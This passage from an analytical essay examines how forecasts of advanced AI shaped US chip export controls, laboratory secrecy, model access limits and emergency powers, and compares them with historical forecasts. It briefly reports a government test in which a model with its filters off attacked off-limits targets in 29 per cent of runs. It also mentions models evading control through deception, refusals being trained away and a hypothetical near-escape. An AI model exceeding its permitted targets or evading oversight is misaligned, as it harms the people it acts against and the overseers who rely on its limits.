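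John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The more immediate cause of its timing was Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips reportedly worth more than $4 billion. American intelligence suspects her of spying for China, which China denies. Megaspeed had earlier denied illegally shipping chips to China (Catalini and Rugaber, *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*).

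The scandal exposed a months-long dispute. Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies, but that "Commerce has the pen". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote unnamed sources who say Lutnick held back for fear of escalating the trade war with China. They found that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year. Commerce denied their account of a confrontation between the two secretaries. Curi and Caputo also cite a *New York Times* report that a senior Commerce official stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

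BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of the split. It adds that BIS had long advised companies that renting out computing capacity is not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its powers to such services. Officials may therefore have claimed a power they had earlier thought only Congress could grant.

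The scandal does not fully explain the rule, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported by late August that officials were drafting it. Rented chips were a known gap that some officials wanted to close, and the resignation probably determined when they succeeded.

### What the controls have done

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output had about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that this figure would fall to about 2 per cent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. If he is right, supporters of selling chips to China have overstated how quickly a ban creates a rival. But Huawei had obtained more than two million chip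 components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so its output did not show what Chinese companies could make alone.

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Beijing caused some of that loss by telling companies to avoid Nvidia's weaker chips.

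Estimates of smuggling are very rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is well over half the number of chips Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were generally better. Even the top of the range falls short of Amodei's millions. Nobody has a comparable estimate for rented chips, which may matter more because renting appeared to be legal.

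Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2025 it put the best open models from any country about three months behind the frontier. Seven months is much less than Sullivan might have hoped for, but it is hard to say how long the lag would be without the controls. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chips last for years, so models in 2025 still ran partly on chips bought before BIS closed the gaps in its rules. A shortage may also first limit how many customers a company can serve, which a comparison of the best models would not show.

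These effects don't show why officials adopted the controls. A control meant as a bargaining counter can work well, and one adopted for its stated purpose can fail.

### Forecasts, deals and lobbying

If officials had believed a forecast like Amodei's and acted on it, they would have tightened the controls as 2026 approached and refused to trade them away. If they had used the forecast only as a pretext, they would have changed the controls to suit the deals they were making, while their speeches about the future stayed much the same.

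Under Biden, every major change to the chip controls tightened them, while forecast dates for advanced AI were getting earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But ordinary rivalry with China would also have produced the same rules. Concern for smooth diplomacy did not drive the policy, since BIS issued its 2022 and 2023 rules about a month before Biden's meetings with Xi in those years.

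Under Trump, the government loosened the controls in 2025 and early 2026, just as the period covered by Amodei's forecast was beginning. The H20 is the clearest case, because officials banned it and lifted the ban within three months while the forecasts barely changed. Two cabinet secretaries then cited the trade deal as a reason for lifting the ban. The easing of November 2025 also followed talks with China.

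A forecast that AGI is far off can't explain why the Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, though it could explain why the administration reversed course in July. On the numbers in the table, an official who expects AGI to be far off has a good reason to sell. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, but he wrote this in August, after the reversal.

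Nvidia's interests explain less than the scandal might suggest. According to Radar Online, Lutnick said in January 2026 that he had promised Huang "really easy access to the president". Huang had that access in April 2025 but lost. He won in July, when the government also wanted magnets, and Nvidia lost again in November 2026. The company seems to have got its way mostly when what it wanted also suited a foreign deal.

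None of these explanations fits the November 2026 rule well. No forecast prompted it, and the government issued it days before Trump met Xi, when it had the most reason to avoid a quarrel. According to Burris in *Trump Cabinet brawl*, Bessent said on CNBC that same week that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, which gave China no "technological advantage". But the government had been willing since January to license the H200, which is above the H100 because it has more and faster memory.

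Expectations about AI still mattered in these deals. A government can bargain with chips only if the other side wants them and believes the seller might withhold them, and both governments thought AI chips would shape much of the future. A belief about AI can therefore lead a government to impose a control, and a trade dispute can later lead it to remove that control. Asking whether the forecast caused the policy as a whole or only justified it obscures this, so the question is better asked of each change. Trade or domestic politics better explains most of the changes since April 2025.

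This case can't show what officials privately believed. Comparing the two administrations is not a controlled experiment, because they had different people, donors and trade policies, and classified assessments of Chinese AI may have changed at times outsiders don't know. The case is also weak evidence about policies that cost business less, where officials might follow a forecast more steadily because nobody powerful objects. Better evidence may exist in Commerce's files. Two Democrats in Congress, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, have demanded that Lutnick preserve his records on Nvidia's exports, and he agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December 2026, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Memos from April and July 2025 would show whether anyone discussed the date of AGI before banning the H20 or before selling it.

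## Can the invoked future be checked? Past cases and secrecy

Memos like these could show whether a forecast influenced an official, but not whether the forecast was right. To judge accuracy, it helps to look at older forecasts whose dates have passed. The four in this table are famous cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often alarms are false. People write books about scares that led to wars, but seldom about warnings that led to sensible regulations.

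| Case | Forecast | Action | Outcome | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than America | A larger American missile build-up | The Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961 | Satellites and a spy |
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic was possible the next winter | Vaccination of over 40 million Americans | No pandemic, and several hundred cases of nerve disease | Monitoring of flu and side effects |
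| Iraq, 2002–03 | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Invasion | Searchers found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme | A search after the invasion |
| Ozone, 1974–87 | Gases called CFCs would thin the ozone layer | An international treaty to phase them out | The ozone layer thinned faster than forecast and is now slowly recovering | Measurements from the ground, aircraft and satellites |

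### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the estimates that intelligence agencies approved in early 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers analysts later established.

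| Date | Actual number | Air Force's estimate | Agencies' joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Analysts saw that the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and could not be kept fueled for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

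There was already some evidence against the high numbers. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but by late August they had done only 15. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American contractors' experience that a large force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them.

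The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the sites. This was a fair point, since U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. But a partial search can still rule out a large force, so a claim about hundreds of missiles is much easier to test than a claim about a few. If the Soviets had 25 launch complexes scattered at random, and photographs covered half of the likely places, the chance of missing all 25 would be about one in 33 million, compared with one in two for a single complex.

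Satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). They also correctly predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, while the Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof came from another satellite mission late in 1961.

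By then defence spending was already rising. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, says that within months of taking office he won two extra appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. The Berlin crisis of 1961 also helped him get the extra money. The government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a recording discussed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told Kennedy that the gap was a myth that had done great harm.

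The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that until 1960 US intelligence agencies mostly projected how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and politicians read the figures as how many they *would* build. High numbers helped the Air Force win money and the Democrats win votes, though the article notes that their motives are hard to establish. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also benefited from the high numbers, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

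Secrecy allowed the error to persist. The National Park Service writes that the Eisenhower administration could not publicly use its spy planes' findings without revealing American intelligence capabilities. Voters in 1960 therefore heard the warnings without the best evidence against them.

In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), officials say the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it", and blame the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space. This defence has some merit, but British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made more accurate ICBM estimates, so the American assumptions were also at fault. The agencies did not always exaggerate, either. Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, found that they underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the gap.

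### A pandemic that did not come

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that it had spread among more than 200 of them. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of the response. David Sencer headed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed vaccinating the whole country, and Donald Millar ran the programme.

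Officials had to decide in March because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that time of year, production could not restart for months. In its memo, the CDC argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than "unnecessary death and illness". One adviser wanted to make and store the vaccine, but President Gerald Ford decided to offer it to everybody.

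The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix. Health officials monitoring side effects noticed more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and suspended vaccination on 16 December. Later studies estimated the excess at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Around one in twenty patients died.

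The absence of a pandemic does not show that the forecast was wrong, because experts had privately put the chance of one at only about 2 to 20 per cent, according to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next health secretary. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly 100,000 Americans. If the vaccine would have saved a tenth as many people in a new pandemic, the programme's expected benefit in lives exceeded its 20 or so deaths at any chance of a pandemic above about one in 500.

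The adviser who wanted to store the vaccine had the better idea, because stored vaccine harms nobody if the virus disappears. Sencer and Millar reply that flu would have spread faster than any campaign that waited for it. The pace of the actual campaign supports their argument, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of the population. But when vaccination began in October, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere for half a year, and officials had not decided in advance what evidence would make them change course. Sencer and Millar concede that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to modify or stop. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

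### Iraq's weapons

Lawyers had traditionally accepted a first strike only against an imminent attack, usually one made visible by an army mobilising. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration argued that this standard was too narrow for weapons that enemies can hide. It defended anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration also promised better intelligence, which the new policy badly needed because it could no longer rely on visible mobilisation as evidence of a threat.

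That October the intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and could build a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which Bush had appointed, compared this estimate with what American searchers found after the invasion of March 2003. Almost the only correct judgement was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

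The agencies had made the opposite mistake earlier. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. Having missed one hidden programme, analysts began to demand proof that there wasn't another. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided they were for enriching uranium. The tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission called the result a theory that "almost could not be disproved", which is close to what Massumi says of threats in general. Here the fault lay in how analysts handled evidence, and requiring them to state beforehand what would change their minds might have exposed it.

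The public also saw less doubt than officials did. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, had told the other agencies that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. In its public paper, the CIA said only that "some" specialists disagreed.

UN inspectors provided a better check. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors asked for more time, but the invasion began within two weeks. It led to the deaths of more than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

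The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, its members said they had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that without such an investigation, nobody could say whether the White House had pushed the agencies too little or too much.

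### Ozone and the world that did not happen

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

Scientists' forecasts of the damage kept changing. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 7 per cent in 1976, more than 16 per cent in 1979, and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The next year Joseph Farman and two British colleagues reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by around 40 per cent, which none of the models had predicted. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs. That same month, aircraft flying over Antarctica collected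 the measurements that convinced most scientists that chlorine was the cause. The signatories had acted without proof, which makes this a clear case of precaution. As the evidence grew, they tightened the treaty to a full phase-out.

The warning was right about the cause but badly wrong about the size and location of the damage. An inaccurate forecast can therefore still justify a measure, and forecasters can err by underestimating the damage.

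The ozone layer stopped thinning in the 1990s, but a sceptic can say it would have stopped anyway. As with the closed poultry markets, if a measure works, the disaster that would have shown it was needed doesn't happen.

Atmospheric scientists got round this by modelling the world without the treaty. They built a computer model from winds and from reaction rates measured in laboratories, and checked that it reproduced recorded ozone levels when given actual CFC emissions. They then ran it again as if governments had done nothing. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) let CFCs and similar gases grow by 3 per cent a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065.

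The model's weak point is its assumption that production would grow by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, production would have grown about tenfold between 1987 and 2065, whereas at 1 per cent it would only have doubled. Companies might also have found substitutes without a treaty. But the model's chemistry can be tested against observations. Susan Solomon and colleagues (2016) found that the Antarctic hole was shrinking, and that the season and altitude of the recovery fitted the fall in chlorine. Monitoring also helps to detect cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

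This method relies on chemical reactions, which work the same way whatever people believe about them. Nobody has equations based on measurements for how an AI race or an escaped AI would unfold, so a model of the world without a particular AI regulation would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions.

### Grading the forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI can still be tested against events if they include dates. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of investment in AI in 2026, and a largest data centre drawing about one gigawatt. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, though not all of it was for AI. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner was less accurate on revenue, suggesting that a big technology company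 might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the end of July above $65 billion, and no company is known to have reached $100 billion by then.

These are good results for a forecast that many people thought was wild. But they concern money and electricity, while his recommendations to government depend on what the spending produces. His main claim, that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, cannot be checked yet.

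A self-assessment of AI 2027, made early in 2026, found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025 on measures such as test scores and computing power, while most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario has China stealing an AI model in February 2027 and AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, matching the programmers would take 35 months, which moves the date to about March 2028. The writers had an interest in the result, but they marked themselves down, and anyone can check the figures.

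The test used to check a forecast can itself be faulty. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The best published score that summer was about 75 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct answers, so faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall.

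Expert panels have mostly been wrong in the other direction, underestimating AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent and the result was 50. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked forecasters to estimate the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average estimate was 8.6 per cent among AI specialists and 2.3 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The institute has since said that the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

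One surprise would prove little, since events with a 9 per cent chance sometimes happen. But several misses in the same direction are good evidence that experts have been too slow to expect high test scores, and an official who dismisses early AGI dates because most experts give later ones should take these misses into account. However, companies train models to do well on problems of this kind, so experts may not have been equally wrong about when AI will run a laboratory or replace an office's staff.

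Public measures of AI models are also reaching their limits. METR warned in 2026 that its time horizon estimates become unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. As models improve, the companies that build them will hold more of the evidence about them, and some people want to close those companies to outsiders.

### The case for locking the laboratories

In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories were in effect handing their work to China. He wanted to protect both model weights and the research ideas that make training cheaper. His proposals included cutting data centres off from outside networks, vetting staff much as the government vets people for security clearances, and eventually having the government guard the work.

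The security case for secrecy is strong. A large model costs billions of dollars to develop, but its weights are a file of perhaps one or two terabytes, which a thief with an ordinary gigabit connection could copy in a few hours. The owner can't make the weights secret again, and the thief can train away the model's refusals, so the public would face the same capability without the safeguards. A theft would also remove the lead that a careful laboratory might have used to stop and test, so even people who want slower development have a reason to want good security.

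AI companies have had secrets stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) how much protection a laboratory would need. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand:

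| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same agencies making a top-priority effort |

They thought no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and need help from the government's security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had adopted protections against sophisticated criminals, but it did not claim they would stop a determined state. If a superintelligence would be worth as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, states would certainly try to get past such protections.

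The strictest American precedent for secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It makes information about building atomic weapons or producing their fuel "restricted data" from the moment anyone writes it down, even a private citizen with no access to government files. This information stays secret until officials release it, whereas other information is public unless they classify it. The law did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, since Soviet spies had already copied the design, but it may well have slowed poorer states. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

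Secrecy about weapons also covered up harm. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of the Nevada test site that they were safe. In 1990 Congress created a fund to compensate those who later developed certain cancers.

A rule like the one for restricted data would fit AI badly, because thousands of companies use the same mathematics in ordinary products. It would also hide any evidence that the rule was needed. If an official said that a classified model had come close to escaping, neither Congress's staff nor outside scientists could easily test the claim, and voters would be as unable to check it as they were in 1960. Much of the security concern can be addressed without such a rule. Laboratories should guard weights, training methods and unpatched software flaws, which a thief could use. Publishing test results, accidents and an outside assessment of their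 security gives away much less.

### Models with limited access

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, and released only a small one because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then outsiders could test OpenAI's fear, because they had the smaller versions and had built similar models.

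The 2026 restrictions have firmer grounds. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations that maintain such software, so that they could repair it first. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full functions.

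These restrictions give defenders time, and WannaCry showed how much hospitals need it. They also give the companies the power to choose who can defend themselves early. A large bank may get early access while a small water company doesn't. A frightening model is also good advertising, but a company loses sales by withholding its best product, so the restriction is some evidence that it believes its own warning.

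### What outsiders can still verify

Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws Mythos had found because attackers would have used them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and in practice nobody can produce a second document with the same hash. Once a flaw is fixed, the company can release the report, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had written the report by the date it claimed. This proves that the published findings are genuine, but it cannot show what else the company found and left out.

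Government testers can go further because companies give them the models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, and the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about a well-guarded company. The institute also tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets that the testers had put off limits, compared with 6 per cent for an older OpenAI model. Comparing runs with the filters on and off is the nearest equivalent in AI to the ozone scientists' modelled world, because it shows what a safeguard prevents without anyone being harmed.

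These tests require the company's consent. So did the most revealing inquiry of the year, METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had invited. A company that expects embarrassing findings can decline to invite an inquiry. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would be there before anything went wrong, and they could see training records, ignored alerts and models that the company uses internally but never releases. Their value depends on terms that an announcement doesn't settle. The UN inspectors in Iraq could report to the Security Council over the objections of both Baghdad and Washington. An evaluator whom the laboratory pays and can dismiss, and who needs its permission to publish, would be much weaker. The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September also provides for outside auditors, but it has no legal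 force.

The figures that matter most to arguments about superintelligence still come from the companies themselves. In September Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If that is right, AI is starting to speed up its own improvement, as Aschenbrenner's forecast requires. But Anthropic defined "leads" and used its own models to rate the work. An embedded evaluator could check the figure with little effort by rating 100 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Anthropic's scores. If the true share were 26 per cent, the evaluator's estimate would usually be within about nine points of it, easily close enough to distinguish it from 1 per cent.

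## Emergency powers used in the name of AI

A government that thinks it has no time to check a forecast can use emergency powers, which become available when an official declares an emergency or a national-defence need. Since 2023, American officials have used such powers to make AI developers report their largest training runs and to keep old power stations open. They have also threatened to use them to override a company's limits on military use of its models.

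### How the powers open and close

The United States has been in a declared state of emergency continuously since November 1979 (Little, 2025), although Congress had tried to prevent this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Little traces the Act to a Senate committee's discovery in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The Act ended all four and set rules for new ones.

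Under the Act, the president declares an emergency and names the statutes he intends to use. A declaration can activate powers in more than 100 statutes. The emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice, and Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it.

At first, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, so since 1985 Congress has had to pass a resolution that he can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

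The president can use most of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War (Bloomberg Law, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026), but has since widened its definition of "national defense" to cover energy and critical infrastructure. Trump used the Act in April 2020 to keep slaughterhouses open. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have made it a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries.

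The third power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary order a power station to run. Until 2025, officials used it mostly during storms and heatwaves.

| | What opens it | What it allows | How it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A presidential declaration | Use of emergency powers in other statutes | Lapse after a year without renewal, revocation by the president, or a resolution of Congress |
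| Defense Production Act | For most uses, a national-defence purpose | Putting government orders first, paying for new capacity, demanding information | Most of the Act expires every few years unless Congress renews it |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency, including a sudden rise in demand | Ordering plants to run or lines to connect | Orders that conflict with environmental law last up to 90 days, but are renewable |

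### Which emergencies end

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. About 50 appear to be in force, depending on how one counts a few for which the list shows no renewal. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal documents, put the number at 43 in early 2026. Both figures are well above the 31 reported by Fortune (2019).

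The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. In November 2025 Trump extended it for another year because relations were still tense and the two countries had not finished carrying out their 1981 agreements, according to PolicyRisk's *Iran Sanctions Emergency Extended Amid Lingering Diplomatic Freeze* (2025).

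Most declared emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions, and few Americans notice them. The one George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also expanded the president's power to call up troops. Trump renewed it in September 2026 on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues" (Truthout, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Biden used the same words in a 2024 notice that CounselStack reproduces. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote that nobody had decided to make the related sanctions powers permanent, but presidents kept renewing them because letting them lapse was "unthinkable".

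Roughly 40 of the 91 emergencies have ended, however. Bush's declaration after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. The emergency over apartheid South Africa ended in 1991, and the Covid-19 emergency in 2023. These concerned a storm, a government or an epidemic whose course people could follow. The emergencies over the spread of weapons of mass destruction (1994), terrorism (2001) and malicious hacking (2015) are all still in force. The pattern has exceptions. The Iranian emergency outlived the hostage crisis, and the export-control emergency of 2001 has survived the 2018 statute that largely replaced it, with Trump renewing it in August 2025. But an emergency over what AI might do would probably resemble the one over terrorism more than the one over Katrina.

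### Reporting a training run

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that applied the Defense Production Act's information powers to AI. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including how they were protecting its weights and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.

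Like the later control on model weights, the rule was for models that officials expected. Its threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, which would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips nearly four months to reach if each could do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and ran at 40 per cent of capacity. DeepSeek's V3 needed at most a tenth as many calculations. The dangers listed in the order included help with biological weapons, powerful hacking, and models that evade human control through deception.

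The rule imposed no limits, so it was closer to preparedness than precaution. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to increase production, and that Biden was stretching a wartime law to supervise software. The objection has some merit, but asking companies for information is among the mildest things the Act allows.

The rule was also easy to undo because it depended on one president's order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished a regulation to make the reports quarterly. The dangers Biden had cited had not receded, so this exceptional measure ended for political reasons, within 15 months. Biden's order had also drawn on the 2015 hacking emergency, partly to identify foreigners who rented American computers to train large models. According to the Brennan Center's list, Trump kept that emergency in force, renewing it in March 2026.

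### Old power stations for new data centres

On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump declared a national energy emergency. His declaration said the country's energy supply would soon get dramatically worse because of demand from "the next generation of technology". Three days later, he told the World Economic Forum that America would need to double its energy for AI and that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants built quickly.

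The United States was already producing more oil and gas than any other country, so this emergency was in large part about future shortages. The declaration defined energy to include coal, gas and uranium but left out wind and solar power, which someone worried only about a shortage would have included. It directed the Army Corps of Engineers to use its emergency procedures to speed up permits. In May 2025 a group of states sued, arguing that agencies were cutting short legally required environmental reviews.

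An executive order in April 2025 named AI data centres as a cause of rising electricity demand and directed the energy secretary to speed up his use of section 202(c). On 23 May the secretary ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner planned to close it, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. By the end of the year he had issued similar orders for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit he ordered to stay available had already stopped running because of a broken valve.

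The forecast behind this policy appeared in the Energy Department's *Resource Adequacy Report*, published in July 2025. The department expected data centres to add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030. It calculated that if 104 gigawatts of power stations closed as planned, hours without enough power would rise about a hundredfold, from roughly eight a year to more than 800. Even if none of them closed, its model showed a thirty-fourfold rise. On the department's own figures, keeping old plants open would reduce shortages, but preventing them would depend mostly on new supply. The result also depends on how much new capacity companies build by 2030. The department expected 209 gigawatts, but counted only 22 as firm, meaning available at any hour.

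A single order can be judged without waiting until 2030. Campbell's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September 2025, or roughly $55 million for each 90-day order, and customers across much of the Midwest share the bill. If a serious blackout would cost $2 billion, an order pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of one during those 90 days by nearly three percentage points. A reduction that large seems doubtful for the first summer, because the regional grid operator had already secured more capacity than its target. In the department's favour, a national reliability body had warned of possible shortfalls in extreme conditions.

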